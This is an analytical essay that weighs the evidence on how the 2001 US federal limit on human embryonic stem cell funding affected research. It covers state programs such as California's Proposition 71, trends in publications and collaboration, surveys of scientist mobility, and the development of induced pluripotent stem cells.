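Robert Klein, a housing developer, wrote California's Proposition 71 in response to the Bush rule, and 59 percent of voters approved it in November 2004. It authorized the state to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research and created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM) to hand out roughly $300 million a year for a decade. NIH spent $24.8 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2004, according to Scientific American's *Stem Cell Imperative*, so CIRM's planned annual spending was about twelve times as much.

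Taxpayer and religious groups then sued. The state could still legally issue bonds, but it couldn't realistically sell them while the program's constitutionality was in doubt. CIRM borrowed instead, selling notes to philanthropists who would be repaid only if the state won. In April 2006 it used the first $14 million for training grants covering 169 research fellows (CIRM's *Court Upholds Constitutionality of Stem Cell Program*). That July, the day after Bush vetoed a bill to loosen the rule, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger ordered a state loan of up to $150 million. Taxpayers would lose that money if the courts struck down the measure (Los Angeles Times' *State Takes Lead in Stem Cell Efforts*).

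In December 2006, two years after the vote, California had not yet sold any bonds (Geis, 2006, *Rich Donors Help Calif. Fund Stem Cell Research*). The state loan funded the first 72 research grants, worth about $45 million, early in 2007, according to Consumer Watchdog. The California Supreme Court ended the litigation that May, by which time CIRM had awarded $158 million (Los Angeles Times, *Hurdle to stem cell funds cleared*). But Arnold Kriegstein, who ran the stem cell program at the University of California, San Francisco, told Good Morning America that 17 of its laboratories were ready to begin embryonic work and were still waiting for their checks.

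Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and New York also set up smaller programs. In December 2005, New Jersey became the first state to fund research projects. Vakili and colleagues, citing Burgin (2016), put state funding for human embryonic stem cell research in 2007 at $250 million, about six times the federal figure. Burgin's *Human embryonic stem cell research and Proposition 71* concludes that the country benefited on balance from the states' actions.

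Most of the state money went to research that the Bush rule already allowed. Aaron Levine, whose publication counts had shown an American shortfall, and colleagues at Georgia Tech later built a database of nearly 750 grants, worth about $1.3 billion, that the six states made from December 2005 to the end of 2009. Georgia Tech's *States Now Fund Majority of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* reports that embryonic work received 97 percent of the grants in Connecticut and 75 percent in California, but only 21 percent in New Jersey and New York. Even in California and Connecticut, fewer than a fifth of the grants went to projects that were clearly ineligible for federal money, mainly those deriving new lines or using recent ones, according to The Burrill Report's *States now fund majority of human embryonic stem cell research*.

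Levine's team suggests that scientists may have been unable to get the materials or patent rights for such projects, or may have thought that results from well-known lines would be more credible. If the rule had been the main obstacle, more scientists would presumably have used unrestricted money for work it excluded. The states were mostly adding money to a field in which NIH spent little, so "replacement" is a slightly misleading word for their programs. Many of the recipients were also new to the field. In California, 41 percent of grantees had never had an NIH grant for stem cell research, and in Maryland 71 percent had not.

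### Where the papers came from

California produced 30 percent of American papers on human embryonic stem cells between 1999 and 2010, and Massachusetts produced 12 percent. Vakili and colleagues compared states that began funding the research in 2005 or 2006, states that began in 2007 or 2008, and states that never did. Publications in the three groups followed similar trends until about 2007, then rose steeply in the earliest group and declined in the states that provided no funding.

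Vakili's team counts Massachusetts among the early funders, but this is doubtful. Balakrishna reported in 2007 that the Harvard institute received no state money because Governor Mitt Romney had restricted the research, and that his successor had only just announced a funding plan. Massachusetts is also missing from Levine's list of states with dedicated stem cell programs. Its 12 percent probably owes more to private donors and existing universities and hospitals than to the state.

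A later study by Levine's group compared states' shares of stem cell papers with their shares of papers in other fields. In 2012 and 2013, 42 percent of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had a California author, compared with 18 percent of cancer papers, and more than half of the California stem cell papers acknowledged state money (Georgia Tech's *State funding boosts stem cell research in California, other states*). California was a leader before its program began, so the program can't explain the whole gap. Connecticut offers clearer evidence, because it had very little activity in the field through 2005 and about two-thirds of its later papers acknowledged state money. Maryland's and New York's shares of stem cell papers only kept pace with their shares of other fields, and about 3 percent of their stem cell papers mentioned state funding.

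This is reasonable evidence that large state programs raised output in the states that paid for them. It doesn't show how much they added to the national total, because California may have gained some of its papers by attracting scientists from other states.

### The recovery came before the state grants

The dates don't support the connection Vakili and colleagues draw between the end of the American lag and the arrival of state money in 2005. In Furman's yearly estimates, about two-thirds of the improvement between 2003 and 2007 came in 2004. If a paper takes six months to a year to appear, the work behind the 2004 papers started in 2003 or early 2004. At that point California had not yet voted on state funding, and New Jersey's first grants were almost two years away.

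Furman and colleagues briefly make the same point. State money could have helped sustain the recovery, but even in 2007 most papers would have come from projects that began before California's first research grants. The split between funded and unfunded states around 2007 fits the grant dates much better than the recovery does, so state money probably had its effect after Furman's data end.

The best-known private efforts also came too late to explain the 2004 jump. Melton released his lines that March, and the Harvard institute paid its first grants in 2005. Older private money, such as Geron's, could have contributed, and so could the federal program. By 2003 NIH was making grants and had clarified its accounting rules, and the supply of approved lines was growing. A scientist who received cells and a grant in early 2003 could have published in 2004. No study separates those years' papers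 by funder, so the federal explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the dates better than Proposition 71 does. If it is right, part of the early decline came from a delay in starting the permitted research.

### Which institutions recovered

Furman and colleagues divided American institutions into the top 25 research universities and all others. Follow-on work fell by an average of about 33 percent at the top universities and 46 percent elsewhere, compared with foreign work and the pattern in RNAi. They give no margins of error for these averages, so the 13-point difference is not strong evidence by itself. The yearly pattern is more informative, because it shows that the top universities fell behind in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely, while the others fell behind in 2001 and had made up only part of the loss by 2007.

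This also helps explain the early drop in 2001. Output at the top universities fell only once the August announcement could have affected it, and most of the decline before then came from other institutions.

Furman and colleagues attribute the difference to funding. Their interviews suggested that the rule restricted research most where federal grants mattered most, and that institutions that could find private donors were less affected. Harvard fits this account. It led nine papers citing the core articles up to 2001 and 59 from 2002 to 2007, a more than sixfold rise, while the American total rose less than fourfold.

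The figures support the claim that the top universities recovered better, but they can't show how much of the advantage came from private funding. Rich universities also win more federal grants, and they could afford lawyers to work out what the rule allowed. The "elsewhere" group combines poorer universities with Geron, which did not depend on federal grants, and the National Institute on Aging, a federal laboratory with 43 papers after 2001 and no obvious way to replace federal money.

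### Work with scientists abroad

In Vakili's collection, almost 30 percent of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had foreign co-authors. Furman and colleagues found that papers by purely American teams fell most after the policy change. Papers by teams of American and foreign authors fell in 2001 but showed no measurable loss after that.

A foreign partner could supply newer cells, the skill to keep them alive, and a laboratory where the American funding rule did not apply. The American researchers could then do complementary work at home, though federal grants still could not pay for their share if it involved an excluded line. Joint work was also difficult because few foreign laboratories had the necessary experience before 2001, and partners had to reconcile two sets of laws.

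Vakili and colleagues argue that Americans considered the law when choosing co-authors. From 2002 to 2010, American stem cell scientists worked with co-authors in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with those in restrictive ones. The ratio was 1.5 in the comparison fields, RNAi and other stem cell research. Germany was a less frequent partner than in the comparison fields, and Japan ranked ninth, although it was one of the top two partners in those fields.

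However, most of the available partners were in permissive countries. By Vakili's count, those countries produced 4.9 times as many papers on human embryonic stem cells as restrictive ones did, but only about 1.5 times as many in other stem cell research and in RNAi. If Americans had picked foreign partners at random from each field's authors, the pattern would have been much the same, and slightly stronger in embryonic stem cells. The 3.9 figure is good evidence that restrictive laws reduced research in Germany or Japan, but it is weak evidence that the American rule pushed Americans toward partners in Britain or Israel.

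A comparison over time is a better test. Furman and colleagues list, for each of 20 countries, how many papers citing the core articles had both American authors and authors from that country. The following totals group those countries as Vakili does, and a paper with co-authors in two foreign countries counts twice.

| Joint papers with American authors | Up to 2001 | 2002–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Stem cells, permissive countries | 64 | 329 |
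| Stem cells, restrictive countries | 51 | 164 |
| RNAi, permissive countries | 178 | 1,380 |
| RNAi, restrictive countries | 110 | 945 |

American stem cell scientists shifted toward partners in permissive countries after 2001. The ratio of permissive to restrictive partners rose from 1.3 to 2.0 in stem cells, while it fell from 1.6 to 1.5 in RNAi. Much of the change comes from South Korea, China and Singapore, which had no joint stem cell papers with Americans in the first period and 74 in the second. Without those three, the ratio rises only to 1.6. All three were building up the field at the time, so some of the new partnerships would probably have formed under any American policy. Germany, where deriving embryonic stem cell lines was a crime, was the most frequent partner in both periods.

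### Joint work on new lines

Moon and Cho found foreign co-authors on 70 percent of American papers about derivation, the work that was hardest to fund at home, compared with 37 percent of those about differentiation, 39 percent of those about medical application and 23 percent of American RNAi papers. This is consistent with Americans going abroad to escape the rule. Their figure for all American papers on human embryonic stem cells is 41 percent, which is higher than Vakili's, but their collection is smaller and ends two years earlier.

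The difference between subfields is large, but its timing is awkward for the idea that the 2001 rule created it.

| American papers with foreign co-authors | 1998–2001 | 2002–2005 | 2006–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | 2 of 2 | 4 of 5 | 20 of 30 |
| All human embryonic stem cell papers | 10 of 14 | 43 of 108 | 122 of 301 |

Joint work was most common before the rule, when only a handful of laboratories in the world had the cells and there were no federal grants to study them. It became less common as American laboratories got cells and money of their own. The Dickey-Wicker amendment, which was in force throughout, explains the high rate of joint work in derivation at least as well as the Bush rule does.

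Moon and Cho also scored the laws of the countries represented on each paper from 1 (permissive) to 4 (prohibitive), with the United States at 2. Derivation papers averaged 1.80, differentiation papers 1.88 and RNAi papers 1.93. Moon and Cho took this as a sign that derivation scientists looked for partners in countries with more permissive laws. The differences are small compared with the standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.6, and the derivation average was most permissive, at 1.50, for the two papers from before 2002.

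Foreign collaboration mattered to the later rebound in derivation. Of the 25 additional American papers in 2006–2008, 16 had foreign co-authors. The number of purely American papers also rose, from one to ten, which suggests that private and state money had begun to pay for new lines in the United States.

### Why replacement was possible

The field was small and cheap enough that a single university's donors could make a noticeable difference. By 2007, the Harvard institute's yearly spending on stem cells of all kinds was more than a third of what NIH spent on human embryonic stem cells. Those donors could not have had the same effect in cancer research, where NIH spent $5.5 billion in fiscal 2008. For this reason, Furman and colleagues warn that such substitution may be limited to a few institutions and to small fields.

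Some donors also cared about this research in particular. Disease charities wanted treatments, and wealthy Californians were willing to lend to a state agency that might never repay them. By August 2006, private donors had given more than $100 million to CIRM and to research programs at the state's universities, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Donors Sustain Stem-Cell Effort In California Amid Funding Battle*. The restriction helped raise money. Klein wrote Proposition 71 because of it, and CIRM's president, Zach Hall, thought Bush's 2006 veto had energized the program "with one stroke".

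These workarounds were possible only because the research remained legal. The rule did not restrict private or state funding, and American scientists could find partners in Britain, Israel or Canada who had cells, expertise and their own governments' support. A restriction that also covered private laboratories, or that several leading countries adopted together, would have prevented most of these workarounds.

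Replacement funding was less dependable than federal grants. New Jersey's voters rejected a stem cell bond in 2007, which surprised most observers, according to Bioethics Today's *Stem cell federalism flunks in New Jersey*. Harvard Stem Cell Institute's *The impact of federal policy on global competition in stem cell research* warns that states are quicker than the federal government to cut research in a weak economy, and that their differing rules make it harder for scientists in different states to work together. Company funding depended on expected profits. CIRM lent Geron $25 million for its trial in patients with spinal cord injuries, but there are only about 6,000 to 12,000 such injuries a year. Fossett's *Geron, Stem Cells & California's $25 Million* suggests that the likely income did not justify the cost of further trials. Geron gave up stem cell research in 2011.

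## Whether stem cell scientists moved

In the summer of 2001, some American scientists warned that colleagues who worked on human embryos would leave the country. Their main example was Roger Pedersen, a professor of reproductive genetics at the University of California, San Francisco, who announced on July 16 that he was moving to the University of Cambridge. Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK* (2001) quoted Lawrence Goldstein, a cell biologist in San Diego, who thought an exodus could follow if the federal government stayed out of the field for years while good results came from Britain. Politicians and journalists repeated the warning for the rest of the decade.

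### Roger Pedersen's move to Britain

Pedersen announced his move more than three weeks before Bush announced the rule, and had decided to move even earlier. According to *A refreshing change of climate* (Manier, 2007), he was the first American to apply for federal money for embryonic stem cell research under the August 2000 guidelines. On April 12, 2001, the NIH phoned to say it had suspended consideration of his application. He had spent four years building up his laboratory for this work, and he concluded that he would have to change its direction or leave. Cambridge happened to make him an offer at almost the same time. That April, he also had to suspend his privately funded work on new stem cell lines at the San Francisco campus.

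His case therefore shows how one scientist reacted when all federal funding seemed to be gone, which would have been harsher than the rule that followed.

Few others could have left on the same terms. Britain's Medical Research Council gave Pedersen an accelerated grant under a scheme that offered leading foreign scientists up to £1 million without a detailed research proposal. His pay still fell by about half, but he was old enough to cover part of the loss with retirement savings. The council had also brought one stem cell researcher from Harvard to Oxford and had heard from several others. But a year after Pedersen arrived, Times Higher Education's *Stem-cell exile raises hopes* (2002) reported that there had been "no stampede". Pedersen pointed out that American scientists had received the first federal grants for the work in June 2002, which might discourage others from following him.

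By 2007 Pedersen was trying to recruit Americans to Cambridge but getting few, because he often had to compete with Harvard and with universities in California. Manier concluded that the Bush policy never drove away much American talent. Pedersen's departure may have mattered more as a political argument than as the loss of one laboratory. Vaughan (2012), reporting Pedersen's return to California for a year's sabbatical at Stanford, writes that his departure became part of the case for non-federal funding that led to Proposition 71.

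### Job offers and plans to leave

Levine was the first to ask a large number of stem cell scientists about moving. In September and October 2005 he sent an online survey to 1,033 of them at American universities and nonprofit institutes, including people who worked only on adult cells. In January 2006 he sent a similar survey to members of a society for biochemists and another for physiologists, and kept the answers of those who did not use stem cells. The table combines results from *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) with his figures on job offers.

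| | Stem cell scientists | Other biomedical scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Usable responses | 365 (35%) | 1,029 (27%) |
| Heads of laboratories likely to leave their institution within three to four years | 34% | 21% |
| Postdocs and graduate students likely to leave | 73% | 79% |
| Postdocs and graduate students who would prefer another country if they moved | 21% | 7% |
| Share of job offers that were for posts in California | 34% | 11% |

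The 13-point gap between heads of laboratories may reflect differences in age and job security rather than the federal rule. Only 48 percent of the stem cell group had tenure, against 72 percent of the other group, and 19 percent were over 55, against 39 percent. After Levine used a regression to adjust for age, tenure, birthplace, education and the policy of the scientist's state, stem cell scientists' ratings of their chance of leaving were only 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale, and the difference was not statistically significant.

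An effect of state law remained. Heads of stem cell laboratories in states that restricted embryo research or cloning rated their chance of leaving about 1.1 points higher than their field and state would otherwise predict. That estimate is based on roughly 40 people and concerns moves between institutions, most of which would be within the United States. Everyone in the survey was subject to the same federal rule, so only the comparison between fields could reveal its effect, which was very small after the adjustment.

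Junior scientists' backgrounds are a simpler explanation for their preference for other countries, and Levine attributes the difference between the two surveys to them. Of the postdocs and graduate students in the stem cell survey, 58 percent came from abroad, compared with 46 percent in the other survey, and many of those who named another country had grown up and trained outside the United States.

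*Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (Levine, 2006) reports that heads of stem cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as their peers in other fields to have received a job offer in the previous year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. According to extracts in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), about 12 percent had at least one foreign and one domestic offer, 7.5 times the rate in the other fields. Levine presumed that those with both were weighing whether to leave the country.

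The ratios are large, but 12 percent of the laboratory heads in his sample is only about 25 people. BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* quotes his warning that there were "too few international offers" for firm conclusions, and adds that an offer often doesn't lead to a move. An offer is also better evidence of an employer's interest in hiring than of a scientist's interest in leaving. Universities in Singapore and Britain were building up stem cell research and would have wanted experienced Americans under any federal policy. Scientists can also use a foreign offer to get a raise at home.

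### Where they wanted to work

The clearest result in *State Stem Cell Policies and the Geographic Preferences* (Levine, 2007) is that stem cell scientists favored states with permissive stem cell policies more than other biomedical scientists did. Levine asked both groups which three states they would choose for their research if they could work anywhere. California was in the top three for 89 percent of the scientists who used human embryonic stem cells or expected to, and for 47 percent of the others. For Massachusetts, the figures were 62 and 27 percent. Excluding each person's home state, 66 percent of the stem cell scientists' choices were states Levine classified as permissive, compared with 32 percent of the others' choices.

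In his regressions, a supportive policy was associated with 10 to 14 percentage points of extra preference, and the result held when he dropped California. The preference was weaker or absent in some supportive states. Connecticut had a ten-year program, but only 8 percent of the stem cell scientists chose it, against 5 percent of the other group, and Illinois was slightly less popular with stem cell scientists than with the rest. One reason is that few people had heard of these programs. Only one in five stem cell scientists knew that Connecticut was trying to support their field, compared with nine in ten for California.

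Scientists who knew about California's efforts were 35 percentage points more likely to rank the state in their top three. Levine takes this as a sign that policy shaped their preferences, but people who already wanted to live in California had more reason to follow its news.

When Levine asked for the single most important factor in deciding whether to move, 37 percent of the laboratory heads chose the strength of the network of collaborators at the new place, and only 15 percent chose state funding for the field. Junior scientists most often chose the availability of tenure. The laboratory heads' preference for strong networks favors places that already have many stem cell scientists, and it would have made a move to a new center abroad less attractive.

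Scientists who say they are interested in moving may not move. In one survey question, Levine asked scientists outside New Jersey how interested they would be in working there if the state approved a $380 million program for stem cell buildings and grants. Their average interest rose from 3.0 to 6.9 out of ten. New Jersey's voters rejected the bond for the research grants in 2007, so it is unknown how many would have come. *State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists* (2012), the published version of the analysis, limits the main finding to the early development of the field and says only that state policies may help recruitment.

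### Tracking the moves themselves

A study published in 2021 used the addresses on scientific papers to identify scientists who had moved. It covers scientists in the United States from 1998 to 2008 and uses a version of MEDLINE, a large database of life science papers, that links each author's papers. For example, if a scientist's papers gave a Boston address in the two years before 2003 and a London address in the two years after, the researchers counted a move abroad in 2003.

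The study sorted scientists into four groups by the words in their papers' titles and abstracts, and put those who fit more than one group in the group most exposed to the rule.

| Group | Words in title or abstract | Moves abroad, compared with other life scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Other life scientists | Never "stem cell", and no co-author who had used it | |
| Stem cell researchers | "Stem cell" | The same, except in 1999 |
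| Embryonic stem cell researchers | "Stem cell" and "embryo" or a related word | Higher in most years, with no visible response to the rule |
| hESC researchers | "Stem cell" and "human embryo" or a related phrase | The same until 2002, higher in 2003, lower after 2005 |

The researchers conclude they have no firm evidence that the rule increased emigration. The rise in 2003 lasted only one year, and the difference from other life scientists was not significant at the 95 percent level. However, the same spike appeared when they used only the stem cell researchers as a comparison, and its timing is consistent with the start of an exodus. A scientist who decided to leave after August 2001 would have needed time to find a post, and the new address would appear only with the next paper.

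Few hESC scientists moved in any one year, so a small increase could easily be missed in the data. The data are better evidence against a large and lasting increase, and the way the researchers defined the hESC group strengthens this conclusion. They included scientists from three years before a paper on the cells appeared. The group would therefore include someone who went to Britain in 2003 to start such work and published in 2005, but not someone who stayed in Ohio and gave up before publishing. That should exaggerate the share of movers who went abroad, yet the share was still not clearly above normal.

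The word search could also misclassify scientists. Human embryonic kidney cells are a common laboratory tool that the rule did not affect, but a paper that mentioned both them and stem cells would put its authors in the most exposed group. Including these scientists would make any real effect look smaller.

The evidence for California is stronger. Of the hESC scientists outside California who moved to a new city, about 5 percent went to California in 2003, just before Proposition 71, and 12 percent did in 2006. The share then fell to about 7 percent, the norm for life scientists. The rise from 2002 to 2006 was statistically significant, assuming that the groups being compared would otherwise have followed the same trend. The hESC scientists already in California also became less likely to leave.

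Most of these people must have moved in the expectation of state funding, since California awarded its first research grants only in 2007. Levine notes that prominent California scientists were talking openly about recruitment within days of the vote in November 2004. By late 2005, several institutions had announced successful recruitments.

The researchers also suggest that California and the other supportive states prevented an exodus of scientists from the country. They cite the fact that moves abroad rose when moves to California fell, and vice versa. Some of this pattern arises because every figure is a share of the people who moved, so a larger share for California leaves a smaller share for all other destinations. Emigration could also have fallen after 2003 because federal grants and approved cells had become easier to get. There is good evidence that Proposition 71 drew scientists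 from other states, but little evidence that they would otherwise have gone abroad.

Researchers in the three stem cell groups were 15 to 33 percent more likely than other life scientists to work in a supportive state. But hESC scientists who moved were no more likely than other movers to choose a supportive state. Many hESC scientists already lived in one, and those who did were less likely to move.

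### Leaving the field, or never entering it

A scientist can leave a restricted field without leaving the country. A biologist in San Francisco who stopped working on human embryonic cells in 2002 and went back to mouse cells would appear in the address data as someone who had not moved. Moon and Cho concluded from the low American share of derivation papers that the rule discouraged scientists from that work, but their counts can't show whether scientists had left the topic or had never taken it up.

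Students who chose another field from the start are even harder to find, because they have no stem cell papers and no reason to answer a survey of stem cell scientists. Pedersen called this an "invisible brain drain". He told Manier that many young researchers had described choosing a less controversial area of medicine because the future of stem cells looked so uncertain after Bush's decision. His account is second-hand and he had left the country over the issue, but he was well placed to hear such stories.

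Levine also worried that the United States could later run short of trained people if young Americans avoided the field and foreign students who planned to go home took their places. His survey offers some evidence against this. In 2005, four years after the rule began, about 35 percent of the stem cell scientists had worked with human embryonic cells, and 58 percent of the rest expected to do so. People already working on stem cells were evidently not avoiding the restricted kind. The many newcomers among California's grantees suggest that people were ready to enter once there was money, though the rule may have kept some of them out until then.

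The address data also cover only scientists who started in the United States, so they miss foreigners who would have come under a different policy but went to London or Singapore instead. Levine's survey found many foreign scientists in American stem cell laboratories, with more among junior scientists than in his comparison fields. The rule therefore probably didn't deter foreigners severely, but nobody knows how many there would have been without it. Policy does seem to affect where scientists choose to work. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* reports that a permissive policy predicted which countries stem cell scientists preferred, although China appealed largely to those scientists in the United States who were of Chinese origin.

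### Delayed and abandoned projects

Levine asked scientists directly about changes of plan during a later dispute over federal funding. In August 2010, more than a year after Obama had revoked the Bush rule, a federal judge halted government funding of human embryonic stem cell research while he considered a lawsuit against it. The NIH was able to resume payments in early September, but the lawsuit continued. Levine surveyed 370 American stem cell scientists that November, according to Georgia Tech's *US stem cell research harmed by uncertainty* (2011). The judge dismissed the case in July 2011, after a higher court had overruled his order (Wadman, in *Court Tosses Embryonic Stem-Cell Lawsuit Blocking Federal Funds*).

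California Healthline's *Survey* reports that 50 scientists, or about 14 percent, were delaying plans for embryonic stem cell research. It also found 34 (9 percent), possibly including some of the same people, who planned to shift away from such work, and 44 (12 percent) who said that uncertainty about policy was impeding their research. If those 34 did shift away, the field lost more people to other topics than anyone has shown it lost to emigration under the Bush rule. But they were reporting their intentions soon after a scare, and some may have changed their minds once the lawsuit failed.

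The scientists were more likely to report a substantial effect from the continuing uncertainty than from the halt itself, according to Cell Press's *Ongoing policy uncertainty is detrimental for stem cell scientists* (2011). They had put off hiring and new projects, and some collaborations had suffered. A halt of a few weeks does a laboratory little harm if everyone knows when it will end, but hiring a postdoc for three years is risky when a court might cancel the grant. Pedersen had reacted to the same kind of uncertainty in spring 2001, before anyone knew what the new president would allow.

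A smaller number of scientists who worked only with other types of cells also reported harm, although the court order did not affect their grants. Many laboratories used several kinds of cells, often to compare them, so a delay in the work on embryonic cells could delay the rest of a project. If the Bush rule had similar side effects, the address study's comparison with other stem cell researchers would understate its impact.

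All of this evidence comes from scientists' own reports, and they had an interest in secure funding, but that interest does not easily explain the differences between states. Levine (2013), in *Policy Uncertainty, Ethical Controversy and Emerging Technologies*, found that scientists in states that funded stem cell research were substantially less likely to say that federal uncertainty was affecting their plans. The difference was largest among those who used human embryonic cells. State laws that declared the research legal or otherwise supported it without funding it made no discernible difference.

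## Work on substitute methods

Scientists who could not get federal money for new embryonic stem cell lines could pursue the same goals by using stem cells from adult tissue, working with animal cells, or trying to make human lines without destroying an embryo. From 2006 they could also turn adult cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells. These induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells became the most successful substitute, and both defenders and critics of the Bush rule cite them as evidence for their side.

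### Adult cells, animal cells and spared embryos

Adult stem cells renew particular tissues. Those in bone marrow make blood, and doctors had been transplanting them for decades before 2001. Louttit (2026), writing for the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, points out in *Public Comment* that the only stem cell therapies with US regulatory approval still use adult cells. He argues that the narrow range of cell types they can become is an advantage in treatment, because some problems with embryonic cells come from their ability to become any cell type. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), however, argues that this narrow range and the difficulty of growing adult stem cells in large numbers keep them from replacing embryonic ones. Adult cells that work well as a treatment for blood disease can still be useless for studying how an unspecialized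 cell becomes a neuron.

Mouse embryonic stem cells had been available since 1981 and were unaffected by the dispute over human embryos. Scientists learned a great deal about pluripotency from them, but human cells need different growth signals, and mouse cells could not be put into patients. Research on adult and animal cells already received most federal stem cell money under Bush, so neither was invented in response to the rule.

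The search for new ways to isolate stem cells without destroying embryos is a better example of policy redirecting research. Kulkarni, Livesey and Dodin (2007), in *Will regulation determine the science agenda?*, observe that regulation usually follows scientific advances, but that in this field policy defined some of the research questions. They think this was clearest in the United States, where federal funding policy prompted research on these methods.

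Bush's bioethics council reviewed four substitute methods in 2005. These were taking living cells from embryos that had already died, removing a single cell from a living embryo (as fertility clinics already did to test for inherited disease), engineering something that would yield stem cells but could never develop as an embryo, and reprogramming adult cells. In 2006 an American company, Advanced Cell Technology, grew two stem cell lines from single cells, but it had taken several cells from each embryo and the embryos did not survive. About a year later, it made lines from embryos that did survive. The Dickey-Wicker amendment was still an obstacle to federal funding, because it also covers research that puts an embryo at risk of injury. Of the four methods, only reprogramming became a major source of stem cells.

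### How reprogramming works

Nearly every cell in the body carries the same genes. A skin cell differs from a nerve cell because different genes are active in it, and proteins called transcription factors control which ones. Shinya Yamanaka, a stem cell scientist at Kyoto University, reasoned that the factors that keep an embryonic stem cell able to become any type of cell might restore that ability to an adult cell.

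Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi chose 24 candidate genes, many of them known from work on mouse embryonic stem cells, and used viruses to carry them into mouse skin cells. They had engineered the skin cells to survive a drug only if a gene typical of embryonic stem cells switched on, so any cell that survived had begun to change. No single gene produced survivors, but all 24 together did. The team then left out one gene at a time to see which mattered, and eventually narrowed the set to four: Oct3/4, Sox2, Klf4 and c-Myc. The resulting cells kept dividing and could form tissues of all the main types.

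The mouse result came out in August 2006. In November 2007 Yamanaka's team reported that the same four factors worked in human skin cells. On the same day, Thomson's group in Wisconsin reported human iPS cells made with NANOG and LIN28 in place of Klf4 and c-Myc.

The first methods for making induced pluripotent stem cells converted fewer than one cell in a thousand. The viruses used to deliver the factors also left their genes in the cell's DNA, and one factor, c-Myc, can cause cancer, so scientists later developed ways to deliver the factors without permanent changes. But scientists could make the new cells from a patient with a known disease, which was a major advantage over using surplus embryos from fertility clinics. The old federally approved lines were least useful for disease research.

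Embryonic stem cell research supplied many of the candidate genes for reprogramming, the method for keeping the new cells alive, and the standard for judging whether they were pluripotent. Thomson's team depended on it even more directly. It picked 14 candidate genes that were more active in human embryonic stem cells than in a more specialized cell type, and first tested them on cells it had grown from an embryonic line. The American Society of Hematology (ASH, 2026) also writes that embryonic work laid the foundation for iPS cells.

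### Whether the rule deserves any credit

Defenders of restrictions see iPS cells as the result of scientists looking for a way to respect a limit set by society. Louttit argues that science always works within constraints and that ethical limits can lead to new technologies. He quotes Yamanaka, who told The New York Times in 2007 that he had looked at an embryo, thought of his daughters, and thought "we can't keep destroying embryos for our research." Thomson also told the newspaper that anyone not at least a little uncomfortable with the research had not thought about it enough.

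Yamanaka's account is good evidence that moral discomfort can motivate a search for substitutes, but not that the American rule did so. He doesn't mention the rule in the quotation, and it did not apply to his laboratory in Japan. Japan had its own constraints on human embryonic research, but the decisive experiments used mouse cells, which were free of such limits in both countries. This weakens any argument that Japan's constraints prompted the search.

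Thomson rejected the idea that his result vindicated the policy. In a Washington Post article in December 2007, he and Alan Leshner, the head of a large American scientific society, argued that both teams had depended entirely on earlier embryonic stem cell research and had succeeded despite the restrictions. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second is less clear in Thomson's own case, because the rule allowed federal funding for his original lines and NIH grants helped pay for his reprogramming work. Working under the rule, his laboratory reported making human iPS cells on the same day as the laboratory that had invented the method.

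Nobody has measured whether the rule delayed iPS cells, though critics also say it set the field back by years. It might have, if more laboratories with more cell lines would have found the reprogramming factors sooner. But the mouse result needed no human embryos, and the human result followed only 15 months later. The evidence of delay is better for early research on embryonic cells themselves, where American follow-on work fell behind in 2002 and 2003.

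In *Incentivizing Effort Allocation Through Resource Allocation*, Blomfield and Vakili (2023) tested whether the rule generally pushed scientists toward alternatives. They looked at what American stem cell scientists published in areas other than human embryonic cells. Output in those areas fell, and it fell most among the most able scientists. It should have risen if the rule had simply moved their effort there.

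Restricting one line of research can also reduce work on its substitutes. A formal model offers an explanation, in which a scientist divides a fixed amount of effort among projects and resources for one of them become harder to get. Suppose a biologist spends 20 hours a week on embryonic cells and 20 on adult ones. After the rule, the same embryonic experiments take 28 hours, because she also has to find private donors and keep separate accounts. If she gives up the embryonic project, she has 40 hours for adult cells, but if she continues it, she has only 12. The time left for adult cells therefore depends on how much she wants to continue the restricted work. The best scientists may have had the most promising embryonic projects and the best chance of finding a donor, which would make them more likely to continue.

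This is the most direct evidence on whether restrictions redirect research, and it goes against the claim that a funding limit automatically strengthens the permitted alternatives. It also strengthens the objection to one of Vakili and colleagues' tests, which used other stem cell research as an unrestricted comparison. But it measures how much scientists published, and a policy could reduce that total while leading a few people to try something new, which would fit the work on embryo-sparing methods.

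### Laboratories that used both kinds of cell

American scientists quickly adopted iPS cells once they existed, and many politicians and commentators concluded that embryonic cells were no longer necessary. Owen-Smith reports in *Expand and Regularize Funding for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* that two scientists who worked with adult stem cells were among the plaintiffs in the lawsuit that stopped federal funding for embryonic work in August 2010. They claimed that embryonic research was drawing federal money away from iPS cells.

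Christopher Scott, a bioethicist at Stanford University, and colleagues including Owen-Smith and DeRouen tested this account in 2011 by sorting more than 2,000 papers from 2007 to 2010 by whether the scientists had used human embryonic stem cells, human iPS cells or both (Conger 2011, *Policies aimed at curtailing embryonic stem cell research would also hurt iPS*).

| | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
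| Papers reporting work with iPS cells | 15 | 158 |
| Of these, papers that also used embryonic cells | 3 (20%) | 98 (62%) |

The second row grew as a share of the first because scientists were comparing iPS cells with embryonic ones. If iPS cells had been replacing embryonic cells, that share should have shrunk. Scientists needed to know whether an iPS cell behaved like an embryonic cell, and research had already found significant differences. The senior authors were also largely the same people. In 2008 and 2009, 55 published work with both kinds of cell and only 14 with iPS cells alone. Scott's team found few newcomers, contrary to the popular view that an easier technique had opened the field to them. Scott said that "the old guard" was working hard to develop new iPS lines.

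Scott's team concluded from this overlap that a cut to embryonic research would also damage iPS research. A postdoc comparing the two cell types can't finish the work after losing the grant for the embryonic half, and the laboratory may lose the postdoc. This is consistent with Levine's 2010 survey, in which scientists working with other cells reported harm. The judge had asserted that his ruling would have little effect even on scientists who used embryonic cells. *Ongoing policy uncertainty is detrimental for stem cell scientists* notes that the survey contradicts this claim.

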